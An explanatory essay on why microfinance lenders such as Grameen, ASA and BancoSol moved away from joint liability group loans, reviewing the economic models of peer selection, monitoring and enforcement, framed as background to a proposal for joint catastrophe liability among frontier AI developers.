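# Why microfinance lenders gave up joint liability, and what that implies for liability among AI developers

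## How group loans work and what joint liability means

Microfinance is the provision of small loans, savings accounts and insurance to people whom ordinary banks turn away as too poor. Its best-known institution is Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which the economist Muhammad Yunus began as a research project in 1976 and which became an independent bank in 1983. Grameen lent without collateral, mostly to women in groups of five, and reported that nearly all of them repaid. Lenders in more than 100 countries have since adapted the method. Many observers attributed this repayment record to joint liability, meaning that the members of a group were responsible for one another's debts. Under individual liability, each borrower is responsible only for her own loan.

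Since about 2000, several of the lenders that made joint liability famous, including Grameen, have dropped or relaxed it, often while keeping the groups. Their move away from it raises the question of whether it should be imposed on others.

A proposal in AI policy also relies on joint liability. The companies that build the most capable AI models ("frontier developers") would have to pay for a catastrophe if the company that caused it could not afford to. Each company would then have a reason to monitor its rivals, just as a borrower who might lose her next loan if her neighbour defaults has a reason to monitor her neighbour.

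### Why banks did not lend to people without collateral

In the mid-1970s, in the village of Jobra, Yunus met a woman who made bamboo stools. She had no money for the bamboo, which cost about 20 cents, so she borrowed from a middleman who made her sell him the stools at his own price. That left her two cents on each. *Guidelines for Establishing and Operating Grameen-style Microcredit Programs* (Alam and Getubig 2010), a manual that draws on Grameen's own training materials, retells the story and adds that 42 villagers were in a similar position, with debts totaling 27 dollars. Yunus lent them the money himself and then asked the local banks to take over. The bankers refused because they did not believe the poor would repay.

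Banks had some grounds for doubting that they could lend to the poor. *The economics of lending with joint liability* (Ghatak and Guinnane, 1999) describes four difficulties. First, before making a loan, a bank cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones. If it charges everyone the same rate, the safe borrowers cover the losses from the risky ones, and the rate may rise until the safe ones stop borrowing (economists call this adverse selection). Second, after making the loan, the bank cannot see how the borrower uses the money. Third, if she reports that her business has failed, checking costs more than a tiny loan can justify. Fourth, if she can pay but refuses, the bank has little to threaten her with, because she owns nothing worth seizing and a lawsuit costs more than the debt.

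The problem of how she uses the money is one of moral hazard, which means taking more risk or less care because someone else bears part of the cost. Suppose a woman will owe 1,200 taka at the end of the year. She can put her loan into hens, which will bring in 1,400 for certain, or into a trading venture that brings in 2,000 half the time and nothing the other half. The hens are the better investment, since the venture returns only 1,000 on average. But the hens leave her with 200 after she repays, while the venture leaves her with 800 if it succeeds and costs her nothing if it fails, an average of 400. She therefore does better with the venture, but the lender collects an average of 600 instead of the 1,200 it would have collected from the hens.

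If she had pledged a field worth 1,200 taka as collateral, a failed venture would mean losing the field. She would then lose 200 taka on average by trying the venture, so she would buy the hens instead. Collateral also helps a bank sort its applicants, because people who expect to fail will pay a higher interest rate to avoid pledging their land. Lenders cannot use collateral with poor people, who have no land to pledge.

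Borrowers have neighbours who know whether they are reliable and can see whether there are hens in their yards. Economists call it peer monitoring when members of a group watch how the others use their money and whether they can pay. Neighbours can also easily punish a defaulter through social sanctions, in which she loses standing, help or friendship. A bank has no comparable power over her. But neighbours have no particular reason to do the bank's work unless her default costs them something, as it does under joint liability.

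The idea is much older than Grameen. Credit cooperatives appeared in Germany in the 1850s, and by the First World War there were about 19,000 of them, holding some 8% of German banking liabilities. Rural cooperatives usually required a borrower to have a co-signer who would pay if he did not. Ghatak and Guinnane found a case from 1908 in which two brothers, both labourers, each borrowed 100 marks (five to seven weeks' wages for a farm worker) at 5% interest, with the other's signature as the only security.

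### The classic Grameen loan

"Classic" refers to the system Grameen ran before a redesign called Grameen II, which the bank introduced between March 2001 and August 2002, according to MicroSave's *Grameen II* (2006). The classic loan is the one that other lenders copied and economists theorized about.

To qualify, a household had to own less than half an acre of farmland and have few other assets. Applicants formed their own groups of five. The members had to be of the same sex, live in the same village and know one another. Close relatives could not join the same group, presumably so that one family's bad luck would not ruin all five members. The group then attended at least seven days of training, for an hour or two a day. Each woman brought a small sum to every session, and one of them took the pooled money home and brought it back the next day. At the end, a senior officer questioned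 the group and visited the members' homes to check that they were poor enough.

The new group joined a centre, a village-level meeting of several groups that could grow to 50 or 60 borrowers. The centre met on the same day each week, usually early in the morning, with every member in her assigned place. Borrowers collected their loans at the branch office, but nearly all other business took place at the centre in front of everyone. Each woman's loan proposal was presented aloud, and the other members could object to it.

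The five members borrowed in turn. Two received loans first, two more followed if the first pair were paying on schedule, and the group's elected chair came last. Accounts differ on the intervals. Alam and Getubig give three weeks and then a further two, GDRC's *Grameen model* describes a month of observation, and Global Finance's *How Microcredit Works* gives six weeks. In each version, the women still waiting had an immediate interest in whether the first two paid. The chair also checked, within a week of each loan, that the borrower had spent it as she had promised, and the secretary did the same for the chair.

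Borrowers began repaying almost immediately, in equal weekly instalments over a year, and could not clear the debt early in a lump sum. Alam and Getubig put the average loan at about 3,000 taka, or roughly $75, so a borrower repaid about $1.50 of principal each week, plus interest. At the meeting, the chair collected her group's passbooks and cash and passed them to the head of the centre, who handed them to the bank's officer group by group.

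She also had to save. The bank put 5% of each loan into a Group Fund, and every member added a little over five taka a week. On a loan of 3,000 taka, this came to more than 400 taka by the end of the year, over an eighth of the loan. Members could draw on the Group Fund for weddings and for emergencies such as funerals. Borrowers also paid a surcharge equal to a quarter of their interest into a separate Emergency Fund, which insured against disasters, deaths and defaults.

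A woman who repaid in full could take another loan, usually a larger one, up to a ceiling that the bank set for the whole branch. Women who had not repaid got no further loans. This reason to repay is the future-credit incentive, which economists call a dynamic incentive.

The group handed in its money together, so any member's shortfall showed at once. The manual tells staff of Grameen-style programmes not to accept an incomplete payment until the centre has discussed it, and then to walk with the rest of the group to the absent member's house right after the meeting. Her partners might lend her the instalment, and in many cases one of the two funds could cover the loss. If the debt remained, the bank barred all five members from further credit, according to Ghatak and Guinnane, who cite a 1995 study by Khandker and colleagues. Other groups in the centre could lose only through the common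 funds.

### Group lending without joint liability

Group lending is any lending that runs through groups, and joint liability is a term that such a loan may or may not include. Giné and Karlan (2009), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, distinguish the two throughout, since a group may just be a convenient way to collect money. The classic Grameen loan combined joint liability with public repayment at meetings, the incentive of future credit, and savings held as security. Lenders have removed each of these features separately, though people often talked about them as one thing because they came as a package.

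ASA, a large Bangladeshi lender, expanded rapidly on individual liability while still collecting instalments at group meetings. Earlier, in April 1992, a government farm-credit agency in Malawi began to offer new loans to anyone who had cleared her own debt, even if others in her club were in default. This in effect ended joint liability, though the clubs survived, and repayment collapsed. But a drought had ruined the maize harvest, and a rumour had spread that the government had granted every borrower an extension, so it is hard to tell how much the rule change contributed.

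Group meetings can also be separated from joint liability. They save the lender money, since administering a whole group's loans costs only slightly more than administering one, and they let the village see who has not paid. They have both effects whether or not members must cover each other's debts. At BancoSol, a Bolivian lender that borrowed the idea of small groups from Grameen, borrowers were jointly liable, but a third of the groups in one survey never met except by chance.

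Ghatak and Guinnane point out that the prospect of future loans gives a single borrower a reason to repay, just as it does a group. The threat of losing those loans is stronger, though, when one woman's default cuts off credit to five. Some programmes have removed this incentive, perhaps unintentionally. A Bangladeshi government scheme limited each person to four loans. In a Nepalese programme, some farmers who could afford their instalments stopped paying on what they believed would be their last loan.

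Many non-profit lenders cannot legally hold their clients' deposits, so they lend without savings as security. Grameen itself replaced the Group Fund with personal accounts in its redesign.

The early repayment figures are therefore hard to interpret. Ghatak and Guinnane thought that joint liability improved repayment, but conceded that no study had yet worked out how much of Grameen's success it explained. The later retreat from joint liability is hard to interpret for the same reason. A lender that gives it up but keeps the meetings and the promise of a next loan still has two strong means of getting its money back. Good repayment afterwards shows that joint liability was unnecessary alongside those two, but not what it would achieve alone.

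### What the contract required and what lenders did

Grameen denies that it works the way textbooks describe, and perhaps that it ever did. Alam and Getubig reproduce a statement from the bank's website that reads in part, "There is no form of joint liability." The group gives no guarantee, borrowers sign no legal instrument, and the bank does not take defaulters to court. Yunus has also said that a woman does not have to pay for her partners to get further loans.

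This is hard to reconcile with the rule that barred all five. Timing may explain part of the conflict, since the manual came out years after the redesign and the economists were describing the classic system. Grameen and the economists also mean different things by joint liability. Grameen's statement concerns a duty to pay, whereas Ghatak and Guinnane note that joint liability in real programmes often takes the form of refusing credit to the whole group until someone settles the debt. A woman in that position has signed nothing and owes nothing in law, but she still loses the next loan if her neighbour defaults. The economists' usage is more helpful here because that loss is what matters to whether she will watch her neighbour.

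Other lenders went further than Grameen said it did. According to Alam and Getubig, most of its imitators made the group responsible for completing each week's payment, some because they mistakenly believed this was central to the Grameen method. The manual is not entirely consistent on this point. Its chapter on credit discipline, which comes from a network of Asian imitators called CASHPOR, suggests a pledge in which borrowers accept "collective responsibility" for one another, and it lets the lender withhold loans from the member, her group and her centre if they break the pledge.

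Lenders also differed in how many borrowers they made liable for each loan. The Juhudi scheme in Kenya began on Grameen lines, with each small group responsible for its own loans. After every client in some groups had defaulted, it made all members of the larger association liable for every loan in it. Borrowers were then liable for people they had no part in choosing, which removed one of the main advantages of letting groups select themselves.

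Lenders with joint liability rules did not always enforce them. At the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, the members of each group of five guaranteed one another's loans, and the whole centre was liable if the group failed to pay. Giné and Karlan mention in a footnote that the bank's loan officers decided for themselves whether to enforce this, and that many lenders with similar two-layer rules do not enforce them. Any comparison between joint and individual liability therefore depends on how strictly the staff enforced joint liability to begin with.

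Bank records were also unreliable guides to what borrowers did. Ghatak and Guinnane cite Helen Todd's fieldwork in Bangladesh, which found that many loan applications deliberately misstated their purpose, sometimes because the bank forbade the real use and sometimes because the local officer wanted the loan to go through. Todd observed that the other members all knew what each woman was really doing. This is good evidence that neighbours have the information that peer monitoring requires, but nobody had told the bank, which is less encouraging about whether they will use it on the lender's behalf.

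The anthropologist Rahman, in *Micro-credit initiatives for equitable and sustainable development*, studied Grameen borrowers in one community and found that both bank workers and peers put intense pressure on the women at the loan centres. The workers were themselves under pressure to lend more and to recover everything. Many women kept up their instalments by borrowing again to pay off old loans, and their households sank further into debt while the bank recorded them as paying on time.

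## What Grameen, BancoSol and ASA changed, and where joint liability remains

Grameen's repayment trouble began before the flood usually blamed for it. Debts more than two years late rose from 0.7% of the bank's lending in about 1995 to 4.6% in 1997, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Bond (2006) reposted in *Muhammad Yunus and the secret of original accumulation*. By 2001 the figure was 10%, and 19% of loans were at least a year overdue. Tangail, north of Dhaka, was the worst region. Almost a third of its loans were more than two years overdue, although every borrower had repaid when Yunus ran an early trial of his method there.

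Part of the trouble concerned the Group Fund, which members owned together. Staff often had as much say as members over its use, and in the mid-1990s borrowers began to demand their money back, with placards and loudspeakers. Munjurani Sharkan, who had led a group in one Tangail village since 1986, told the *Journal* that she used to start taking the tin roofs off the houses of members who paid late. Then her whole group stopped paying, in protest at how Grameen ran the fund. A former director of Grameen Trust, an affiliate that supports similar lenders abroad, recalled entire groups refusing to pay until the bank gave one member 5,000 taka. Groups that had pressed slow payers to repay were now withholding repayment to put pressure on the lender. Grameen gave way and let members who had saved for ten years withdraw part of their share.

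The loans were also becoming harder to repay. Larger loans meant larger weekly instalments, on a schedule that allowed no variation. Grameen had added housing, seasonal and other loans to its standard loan, and many borrowers were using one loan to pay off another. They could also borrow elsewhere. In one Tangail village, shopkeepers could recite the terms of seven rival lenders.

In 1998, floods covered half of Bangladesh for ten weeks. In a reply to the *Journal* in a Dhaka newspaper, Yunus (2001) explained that the bank had issued new loans without requiring borrowers to repay the old ones first. Staff told borrowers that the old debts would become long-term loans, but the bank never recorded the change in its books. Some borrowers found the combined burden too heavy and stopped paying. The *Journal* reported that Grameen had informally forgiven the old loans. Yunus denied this and said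 that the old loans made up most of the overdue debt. His explanation is plausible for the arrears after 1998, but it cannot account for the rise already under way in 1997.

### The new loan and the new savings accounts

Published dates for the redesign differ because Grameen introduced it in stages. The bank combined its experiments into a single plan in early 2000 and, by Yunus's account, introduced the new system that September. Bank-wide training and conversion began in March 2001, and by December 55% of borrowers had moved to the new system. Yunus announced in April 2002 that "Grameen Bank II has emerged", and the last of the 1,175 branches converted on 7 August 2002.

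The most detailed record comes from Stuart Rutherford, a microfinance researcher whose team followed three branches from late 2002 to the end of 2005. *Grameen II At the end of 2003* (Rutherford, Maniruzzaman and Sinha 2004) describes the new rules from a member's point of view. A single "basic" loan replaced most of the old types. It could run for three months to three years, and a borrower could repay it early. After six months she could also borrow back what she had repaid, which staff called topping up. All five members of a group could now borrow at once, without waiting to see whether the first two would repay.

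A borrower who missed ten weekly instalments in a row had to move to a "flexi" loan, the same debt on an easier schedule that she negotiated with the bank's officer. She could not withdraw her savings until she had cleared it, and her borrowing limit might then start again near the level for newcomers. The bank set aside half the value of a flexi loan against losses.

Grameen replaced the Group Fund with two accounts for each member, one she could draw on at any time and another from which she could withdraw part of her savings after three years. Anyone borrowing 8,000 taka or more also had to pay at least 50 taka a month into a pension scheme. Many members who did not have to join opened pension accounts anyway, because the bank offered about 12% a year on ten-year deposits.

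Flexibility was much rarer in practice than the rules suggested. The researchers found no loans with varying instalments in their three branches, and 87% of outstanding loans in late 2003 still had the old one-year term. In *The New Loan Arrangements*, Rutherford describes an officer who told a woman she could have a longer term, then immediately added that it would cost more and delay her next loan. Staff disliked the flexi loan even more. The weakest of the three branches converted only 26 basic loans to flexi loans in the 18 months to September 2003, and one manager said he would do anything to avoid issuing one. Head office encouraged this reluctance by giving awards to branches with perfect repayment.

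### Repayment, membership and savings before and after

Grameen grew quickly once the new system was in place. Rutherford's *What Is Grameen II?* gives membership and deposits from mid-2002, just before the changeover finished. The Center for Global Development's *Grameen Bank, Which Pioneered Loans For the Poor, Has Hit a Repayment* (2010) and Grameen Bank's monthly reports (2016) give repayment rates for later years, and the bank publishes a current count of members.

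| | Before or during the change | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2.36 million (mid-2002) | 4 million (December 2004) | Rutherford |
| | | 10.86 million (February 2026) | Grameen Bank |
| Deposits | $146 million (mid-2002) | $345 million (end of 2004) | Rutherford |
| | | $2.37 billion (October 2016) | Grameen Bank |
| Yearly profit | about 60 million taka (2001) | 422 million taka (2004) | MicroSave |
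| Repayment rate | 90% (late 2001) | | Yunus |
| | | 96.54% (early 2010) | Center for Global Development |
| | | 99.00% (October 2016) | Grameen Bank |

Membership and savings rose enough that the increase doesn't depend on how they are defined. The repayment rates are harder to compare, because Grameen changed how it calculated them. Under the classic system, Grameen did not count a loan as at risk until a year after its term ended. The new rate divides what borrowers pay in a given week by what their schedules require that week. If the bank gives a struggling borrower an easier schedule, her repayment rate goes up even if she pays no more.

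Belatun Begum, whom the *Journal* interviewed, owed 200 taka a week and had stopped paying after she had to pay dowries for two daughters. The bank offered her a flexi loan at 50 taka a week for six months, followed by a new loan of twice what she had repaid. If she kept to this, she would repay about 1,300 taka and then borrow about 2,600.

Critics suspected that Grameen was hiding bad debts this way on a large scale, but the branch evidence mostly contradicts this. MicroSave had an accountancy firm search the books of the three sample branches for large new loans issued around the time a borrower paid off an old one, and the firm found almost none. The researchers saw a few flexi loans that staff had imprudently turned back into basic loans, but thought these made little difference to the totals. Rescheduled loans were under 6% of the bank's portfolio at the end of 2005 and, according to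 Grameen Bank (2016), 6.7% in May 2016, so rescheduled debt did not build up over the decade.

Growth also improves the figures. New members start with small loans, which rarely go bad, and in late 2005 Grameen was recruiting about 180,000 members a month. The Center for Global Development noticed that arrears had risen sharply whenever the bank stopped growing, and that they were rising again in early 2010, when membership had levelled off at just under eight million. The 99% rate of 2016 suggests that arrears later fell.

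Grameen changed the loan, the savings accounts and the liability rule together, so this evidence cannot isolate the effect of ending joint liability. MicroSave thought that loan top-ups and free access to savings had made loans easier to repay, and found that the end of joint liability had hardly affected the day-to-day running of the centres.

### Was joint liability ever a Grameen rule?

Yunus told Rutherford in December 2002 that he had never intended group members to guarantee one another's loans. He expected them to help solve whatever problem had caused a missed payment, and he attributed the belief in joint liability to economists' imagination. His 1982 pamphlet on the project does not mention joint liability, which supports his account.

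Other evidence counts against Yunus's account. Grameen lending procedures published in 1994 suggest that the bank at some stages recommended a stricter version of joint liability. Well before the redesign, Yunus had also made a rule that nobody should have to cover the dues of a member in difficulty for more than four consecutive weeks. He meant it to restrain his staff, but the limit would have been pointless if members weren't having to pay for each other. Most likely, joint liability was never part of the founding design, but field staff practised it anyway, and head office sometimes encouraged them and sometimes held them back.

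In Bangladesh, strict joint liability was already fading in the 1990s. Refusing a loan to a reliable client because of somebody else's arrears made little business sense, and lenders did it less and less. Grameen's redesign replaced the four-week rule with a rule that no member ever has to pay for another. Even so, the *Los Angeles Times* article *Microcredit Bank Grows Out of a $27 Investment* still mixed the two ideas, reporting that no woman is liable for another's debt but that Grameen regards their collective responsibility as a form of collateral.

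The rules on loan size kept a weaker financial tie between members. According to Rutherford and colleagues, a borrower with a perfect record could see her limit rise by 10%, and by a further 10% if everyone in her centre was also repaying in full. A limit of 5,000 taka can therefore rise to 5,500 on her record alone, and to 6,000 if everyone else is repaying too. A neighbour's default can deprive her of up to 500 taka of extra credit, whereas under the classic system it could have cut her off from all future credit. She still has some reason to monitor her neighbours, but much less than she once did.

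### Pressure after the rule had gone

In the later years of classic Grameen, the officer at a centre meeting would try to collect that week's instalments in full from the members, whoever owed them. He might remind them of their promises, say that he would have to cover the shortfall himself, or hold up requests for new loans. Often he kept everyone there until the money was paid.

MicroSave's researchers kept observing these meetings for three years after the ban and saw little change, except that officers were probably trying even harder. At one meeting in November 2004, 23 of the 50 members came. The officer refused to accept their instalments because so many others were missing, relented, then stopped again when he found that some of the absent women had not sent their money. One member asked to withdraw 500 taka of her own savings, as the new rules entitled her to, but he allowed her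 only 200 and she walked out. The meeting ended in a quarrel, and he went from house to house to collect the rest.

The researchers warned against treating this centre as typical. They described another with calm meetings and few payment problems, but that centre had also run well under the classic system. How well a centre ran seems to have depended more on its members and its officer than on the liability rule.

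The pressure on members did become more limited. Rutherford describes an understanding between staff and members that if the women produced the full sum at each meeting, making each other short-term loans if necessary, officers would not ask them to cover a loan that went permanently bad. Economists call it implicit joint liability when borrowers choose to cover one another's instalments although the contract does not require it. Here the choice was not entirely free, since nobody could go home until the full sum was paid. But a woman who lent her neighbour an instalment could hope to have it back within days, whereas under strict joint liability she might have lost the money for good. Officers still sometimes recovered bad debts from the rest of the centre, by deducting money from new loans or charging every member five taka a week, but the researchers came across only a few cases.

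The ban caused some difficulty for lenders abroad that had modelled their programmes on Grameen as economists described it. In *Lessons from the Grameen II Revolution*, Wright, Cracknell and Rutherford expected the news to challenge the basic operating principles of many of these lenders.

### ASA and BancoSol

By 2001 ASA, once a smaller rival of Grameen, had gone further in abandoning Grameen's methods. It had 1.5 million borrowers and reported that only 0.7% of its loans were overdue by even a week. At that time Grameen did not count a loan as delinquent until it was two years late. ASA's figure was self-reported, and the Center for Global Development later complained that ASA's reporting was far less open than Grameen's had become, but the gap between the two lenders is too wide for definitions alone to explain.

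ASA's managing director, Shafiqual Haque Choudhury, thought that the Grameen approach was ingenious but had not stood the test of time. He told the *Journal* that ASA could never cover its costs if it operated that way. When a woman missed a payment, ASA's staff went to her husband and other relatives. The article says that ASA had dropped borrower groups, but Giné and Karlan write that it still collected instalments at group meetings. Both are probably right, if the *Journal* meant that the small groups with mutual guarantees had gone while the larger weekly gatherings continued. ASA had removed the mutual guarantee, but at least one borrower still felt the pressure of the meetings. When she was leaving her lender in 2004, she told MicroSave's researchers that ASA, Grameen and a third large lender, BRAC, were "all the same" and sometimes kept women sitting all day.

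BancoSol changed for a different reason. It started as a non-profit, became a licensed bank in 1992, and built its business on lending to small groups of market traders and artisans who guaranteed each other's loans. In the second half of the 1990s, consumer-finance companies entered Bolivia's cities and offered the same people individual loans. Many took out several, and when the economy turned down at the end of the decade, they could not keep up with the payments. Associations of debtors held street protests to demand relief. BancoSol began offering individual loans to clients it wanted to keep, and over the following years these became most of its lending.

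BancoSol had less to lose by giving up its groups, since many of them hardly ever met. But for its individual loans, an officer has to visit the borrower's business, work out what she earns and often find a guarantor or collateral. The bank took back the work that joint liability had passed to her neighbours. A lender can afford this on the larger loans that an established trader in La Paz might want, but much less easily on a first loan to a village woman in Bangladesh.

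Grameen, BancoSol and ASA made different changes, though they are often cited together as proof that microfinance outgrew joint liability. Grameen banned the guarantee but kept nearly everything around it, including the groups of five and a small reward for a centre with a clean record. Like Grameen, ASA kept collecting payments in public, but it relied on the borrower's family where Grameen had relied on her group. Only BancoSol's individual loans did without the group entirely.

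### Where joint liability remains

India is the main exception. Its commercial microfinance companies copied the classic Grameen arrangement and still lend mainly to women in joint liability groups that meet at a centre. One Indian programme switched from individual to joint liability, and Carpena, Cole and colleagues found that the same borrowers then missed fewer instalments.

The worst test of the Indian model came in October 2010 in Andhra Pradesh, the southern state where lending had grown fastest. After reports that linked suicides to debt and harsh collection, the state government issued an emergency ordinance that required lenders to register in each district before operating and barred them from collecting at people's homes. Local politicians encouraged borrowers not to pay, and most stopped. Repayment fell from nearly complete to a small fraction of what was due.

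Joint liability could not stop these mass defaults. Four women can cover a fifth member's instalment, but they have no reason to once all five have stopped paying and the lender can no longer threaten to withhold the next loan. Social sanctions also lose their force when nobody in the village thinks a defaulter has done anything wrong.

The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, responded in 2011 by creating a special licence for microfinance companies and limiting each borrower to two such lenders. It did not require them to lend through groups. In 2022 it defined a microfinance loan as any loan without collateral to a household earning up to 300,000 rupees a year, and it capped a household's total repayments at half its income. Indian lenders that use joint liability therefore do so by choice.

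Arrears rose sharply again in 2024, and once more many of the borrowers in trouble had loans from several companies at once. The sector's outstanding loans shrank by more than a tenth in the year to March 2025. The industry body, the Microfinance Industry Network, told its members not to lend to anyone who already had three lenders, and capped a borrower's total debt at 200,000 rupees. Both rules limit how much a woman borrows, which her group had evidently failed to do.

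In June 2025 the Reserve Bank of India reduced the share of their assets that specialised companies must hold in microfinance loans from 75% to 60%, which leaves them more room for other lending. Several of the larger companies had already begun offering individual loans to women who had repaid a few group loans. These lenders increasingly use groups to find out which women are reliable, and then prefer to lend to those women individually.

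## The case for joint liability

Indian lenders that use groups to find out which women are reliable rely on an effect that economists described in the 1990s. People who may have to pay each other's debts choose their partners carefully, and a lender can benefit from that choice while knowing very little about the applicants. Economists also argued that partners would keep each other out of risky ventures and would get loans repaid that a bank could not collect by itself. These arguments depend on different assumptions about what neighbours know and what they can do to one another, so in a given place joint liability may work in one of these ways but not in another.

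### Safe borrowers choose safe partners

Ghatak's *Group lending, local information and peer selection* (1999) showed how joint liability can bring back the safe borrowers whom a uniform interest rate drives away. The numbers below illustrate his argument.

Suppose a lender must collect 105 per loan on average to break even. Half the borrowers in a village succeed 90% of the time and the other half succeed 50% of the time, and anyone who fails pays nothing. Since 70% of borrowers can pay, the lender charges 150. A safe borrower then pays 135 on average and a risky one pays 75. Every business earns 190 on average (the risky ones earn more when they succeed), and its owner could earn 60 working for someone else. She gains from borrowing only if her average payment is below 130, so the safe borrowers drop out. The lender has only risky borrowers left and must charge them 210.

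Now suppose the lender asks borrowers to form pairs. It charges each of them 133, plus another 70 if she succeeds and her partner fails. Everyone would like a safe partner, but safe borrowers value one more, because they succeed more often and a borrower who fails pays nothing. Exchanging a safe partner for a risky one would cost a safe borrower 25.2 on average (0.9 × 0.4 × 70). A risky borrower would save only 14 on average from the opposite exchange (0.5 × 0.4 × 70), so she cannot offer a safe borrower enough, in money or unpaid work, to make up for the added risk. The safe borrowers therefore pair up with each other, which leaves the risky ones to do the same.

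The two kinds of pair now pay different amounts under the same loan terms. A safe borrower who succeeds pays 140 on average, and a risky one pays 168. Including the times they fail and pay nothing, the averages are 126 and 84. The loan is worth taking again for the safe borrower, and the risky borrower is also better off, since she was paying 105 on average after the safe borrowers left. The lender still collects an average of 105 per loan. Ghatak does not claim that everyone always gains, since risky borrowers can lose if too few safe ones come back to bring the interest rate down.

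A lender can also use joint liability to screen borrowers by offering a choice of contracts. In the model of *Screening by the Company You Keep* (Ghatak 2000), safe borrowers accept more joint liability in return for lower interest, because they rarely expect to pay for their partners, while risky borrowers prefer higher interest and less joint liability. *Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect* (Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink) later corrected a mistake in these contracts, which had allowed the payment for a partner's failure to exceed the payment on a borrower's own loan. Under those terms, a successful borrower whose partner had failed would do better to pay off the partner's loan and pretend that both businesses had succeeded.

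The selection argument assumes that borrowers know exactly how likely their neighbours are to succeed, and that a successful borrower cannot refuse to pay. Borrowers must also be able to choose their partners, and Kenya's Juhudi scheme eventually stopped them from doing so. It is fairly plausible that villagers know each other's prospects, since Helen Todd observed that Grameen members knew what each woman was really doing with her loan. It is much less plausible that successful borrowers cannot refuse to pay, and Ghatak assumed this only to isolate the effect of choosing partners. He thought that relaxing such assumptions might help explain group lending's mixed repayment record.

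### Neighbours discourage risky ventures

Joint liability may also change what borrowers do with the money. Stiglitz (1990) argued in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* that Grameen succeeded financially largely because it had induced villagers to do its monitoring.

Suppose the woman choosing between hens (1,400 taka for certain) and the trading venture (2,000 taka half the time) now owes 1,100 taka. The hens leave her with 300 and the venture leaves her with 450 on average, so she chooses the venture. Now suppose a neighbour is in the same position, and each woman must pay 800 taka towards the other's debt if the other fails. If both buy hens, each keeps 300. If both try the venture, each woman has a one in four chance of keeping 900 because both succeed, and a one in four chance of keeping 100 because only she succeeds and has to pay for her neighbour. Otherwise she keeps nothing. Her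 average is now 250, so the two women are better off agreeing to buy hens.

In Stiglitz's model, the risky project needs a larger outlay, so a larger loan makes it more tempting. The lender protects itself by keeping loans small. Borrowers want to borrow more and would promise to use the money safely, but the lender cannot enforce that promise. If each borrower's neighbour must pay a small penalty when the borrower defaults, the lender can safely make larger loans. The penalty makes the neighbour's income less certain, but a lower interest rate fully compensates her if the penalty is small. Both borrowers therefore gain from the larger loans.

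Stiglitz proved this only for small penalties. Grameen's classic rule denied all future credit to a group of five if one member defaulted. That penalty was large, so his proof does not show that the rule was good. He did judge that in groups as small as Grameen's, better monitoring was worth the added risk. In a large group, each member would prefer to leave the monitoring, and the blame for reporting an offender, to someone else. Each would also lose too little from a single default to care much about it.

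The hens example works only because the two women decide together. If one of them agrees to buy hens but secretly tries the venture, she keeps 450 taka on average, since her neighbour's hens never fail and she never has to cover her neighbour's debt. Her neighbour loses 150 on average, because half the time the lender takes her 300 taka towards the debt. The neighbour therefore has a reason to check whether the other woman bought hens, but she also has to be able to act on what she finds.

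Ghatak and Guinnane worked out that the size of the punishment, multiplied by the chance of noticing the deception, must be at least as large as the gain from deceiving, which here is 150 taka. If the neighbour always notices, a punishment worth 150 taka is enough, but if she notices only half the time, it must be worth 300. Watching must also cost her less than the 150 taka she would otherwise lose.

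If the women do not cooperate, joint liability may achieve nothing. Ghatak and Guinnane considered borrowers who choose how hard to work, each taking her partner's effort as given, and found that repayment was the same as under individual liability. A woman pays for her partner only when she herself succeeds, so the payment reduces her reward for working hard, just as interest does. The lender can charge less interest because it collects these payments, but the lower interest only restores the reward that the payments took away. Stiglitz avoided the problem by assuming that neighbours cooperate and that they learn about each other without effort because they live close together. The case for peer monitoring depends heavily on that assumption, and on neighbours being willing to fall out with each other over repayment.

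### Partners cover each other's debts

Even a borrower whose business has done well may refuse to repay, and the lender's main threat is to refuse her another loan. *Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral* (Besley and Coate, 1995) finds that joint liability can encourage a successful borrower to pay for an unsuccessful one, but can also discourage her from paying at all.

In an example in the spirit of their model, two borrowers each owe 110, and each independently succeeds with probability 0.9. A borrower who defaults loses future credit worth 150. Under individual liability, a borrower who succeeds pays 110 to avoid losing 150, so the lender recovers 90% of its loans on average.

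Under joint liability, both women lose future credit unless the lender receives both payments. If one woman's business fails, her partner must pay 220 to save the credit of either of them. Her own future credit is worth only 150 to her, and paying just her own 110 would not save it, so she pays nothing. But suppose her neighbours would also shun her for letting her partner down, which she would count as a loss of another 80. She would then lose 230 by defaulting, so she pays the 220 if her business has earned that much.

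| What happens to the two businesses | Chance | Loans repaid under individual liability | Under joint liability with sanctions | Under joint liability without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 81% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only one succeeds | 18% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both fail | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all loans repaid | | 90% | 99% | 81% |

Joint liability can therefore lower repayment as well as raise it, depending on what a defaulter stands to lose. If she would lose less than 110, she pays under neither contract. If she would lose between 110 and 220, individual liability recovers more, and above 220 joint liability does. *Commercialization and the Decline of Joint Liability Microcredit* (De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2018) gives a general version. If each borrower succeeds with probability *p*, the lender recovers a share *p* of its loans under individual liability. Under joint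 liability, it recovers *p*(2 − *p*) when partners cover for each other and only *p*² when they don't. For borrowers who succeed 70% of the time, the three shares are 70%, 91% and 49%. The choice of contract matters more when business is riskier.

In the example, a social sanction of 69 has no effect on repayment, while one of 71 raises it from 81% to 99%. The threshold would be less sharp in a real village, because incomes vary. In Ghatak and Guinnane's version, a woman whose partner defaults will pay both debts if she has done very well. If she has done only moderately well, giving up the same sum hurts her more, so she would be willing to repay only her own loan. Joint liability helps the lender in the first case, but in the second the lender loses the repayment she would have made on her own loan. The sanction needed also depends on the value of future credit. If she could go to a rival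 lender, so that losing this one cost her only 130, a sanction of 80 would no longer be enough.

The enforcement argument therefore assumes that neighbours know whether a woman could have paid, and are able and willing to punish her if she could. Ghatak and Guinnane point out that this knowledge can also save the lender money. When a lone borrower claims that her business has failed, the lender has to check or risk being cheated. If her partner has to pay for her, the partner will do the checking, and the lender needs to investigate only when both claim to have failed. With the probabilities used here, a tenth of individual borrowers fail, but both members fail in only one pair in a hundred. Where checking is expensive, this saving could allow the lender to lend to people it would otherwise have to turn away.

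Partners who are very close may not need joint liability. Ghatak and Guinnane find that if two women share everything they earn and decide together whether to repay, they behave the same way under joint or individual liability, because they would cover each other's debts anyway. Peer monitoring requires partners to cooperate, but if they cooperate fully, the liability rule doesn't affect whether they cover each other's debts.

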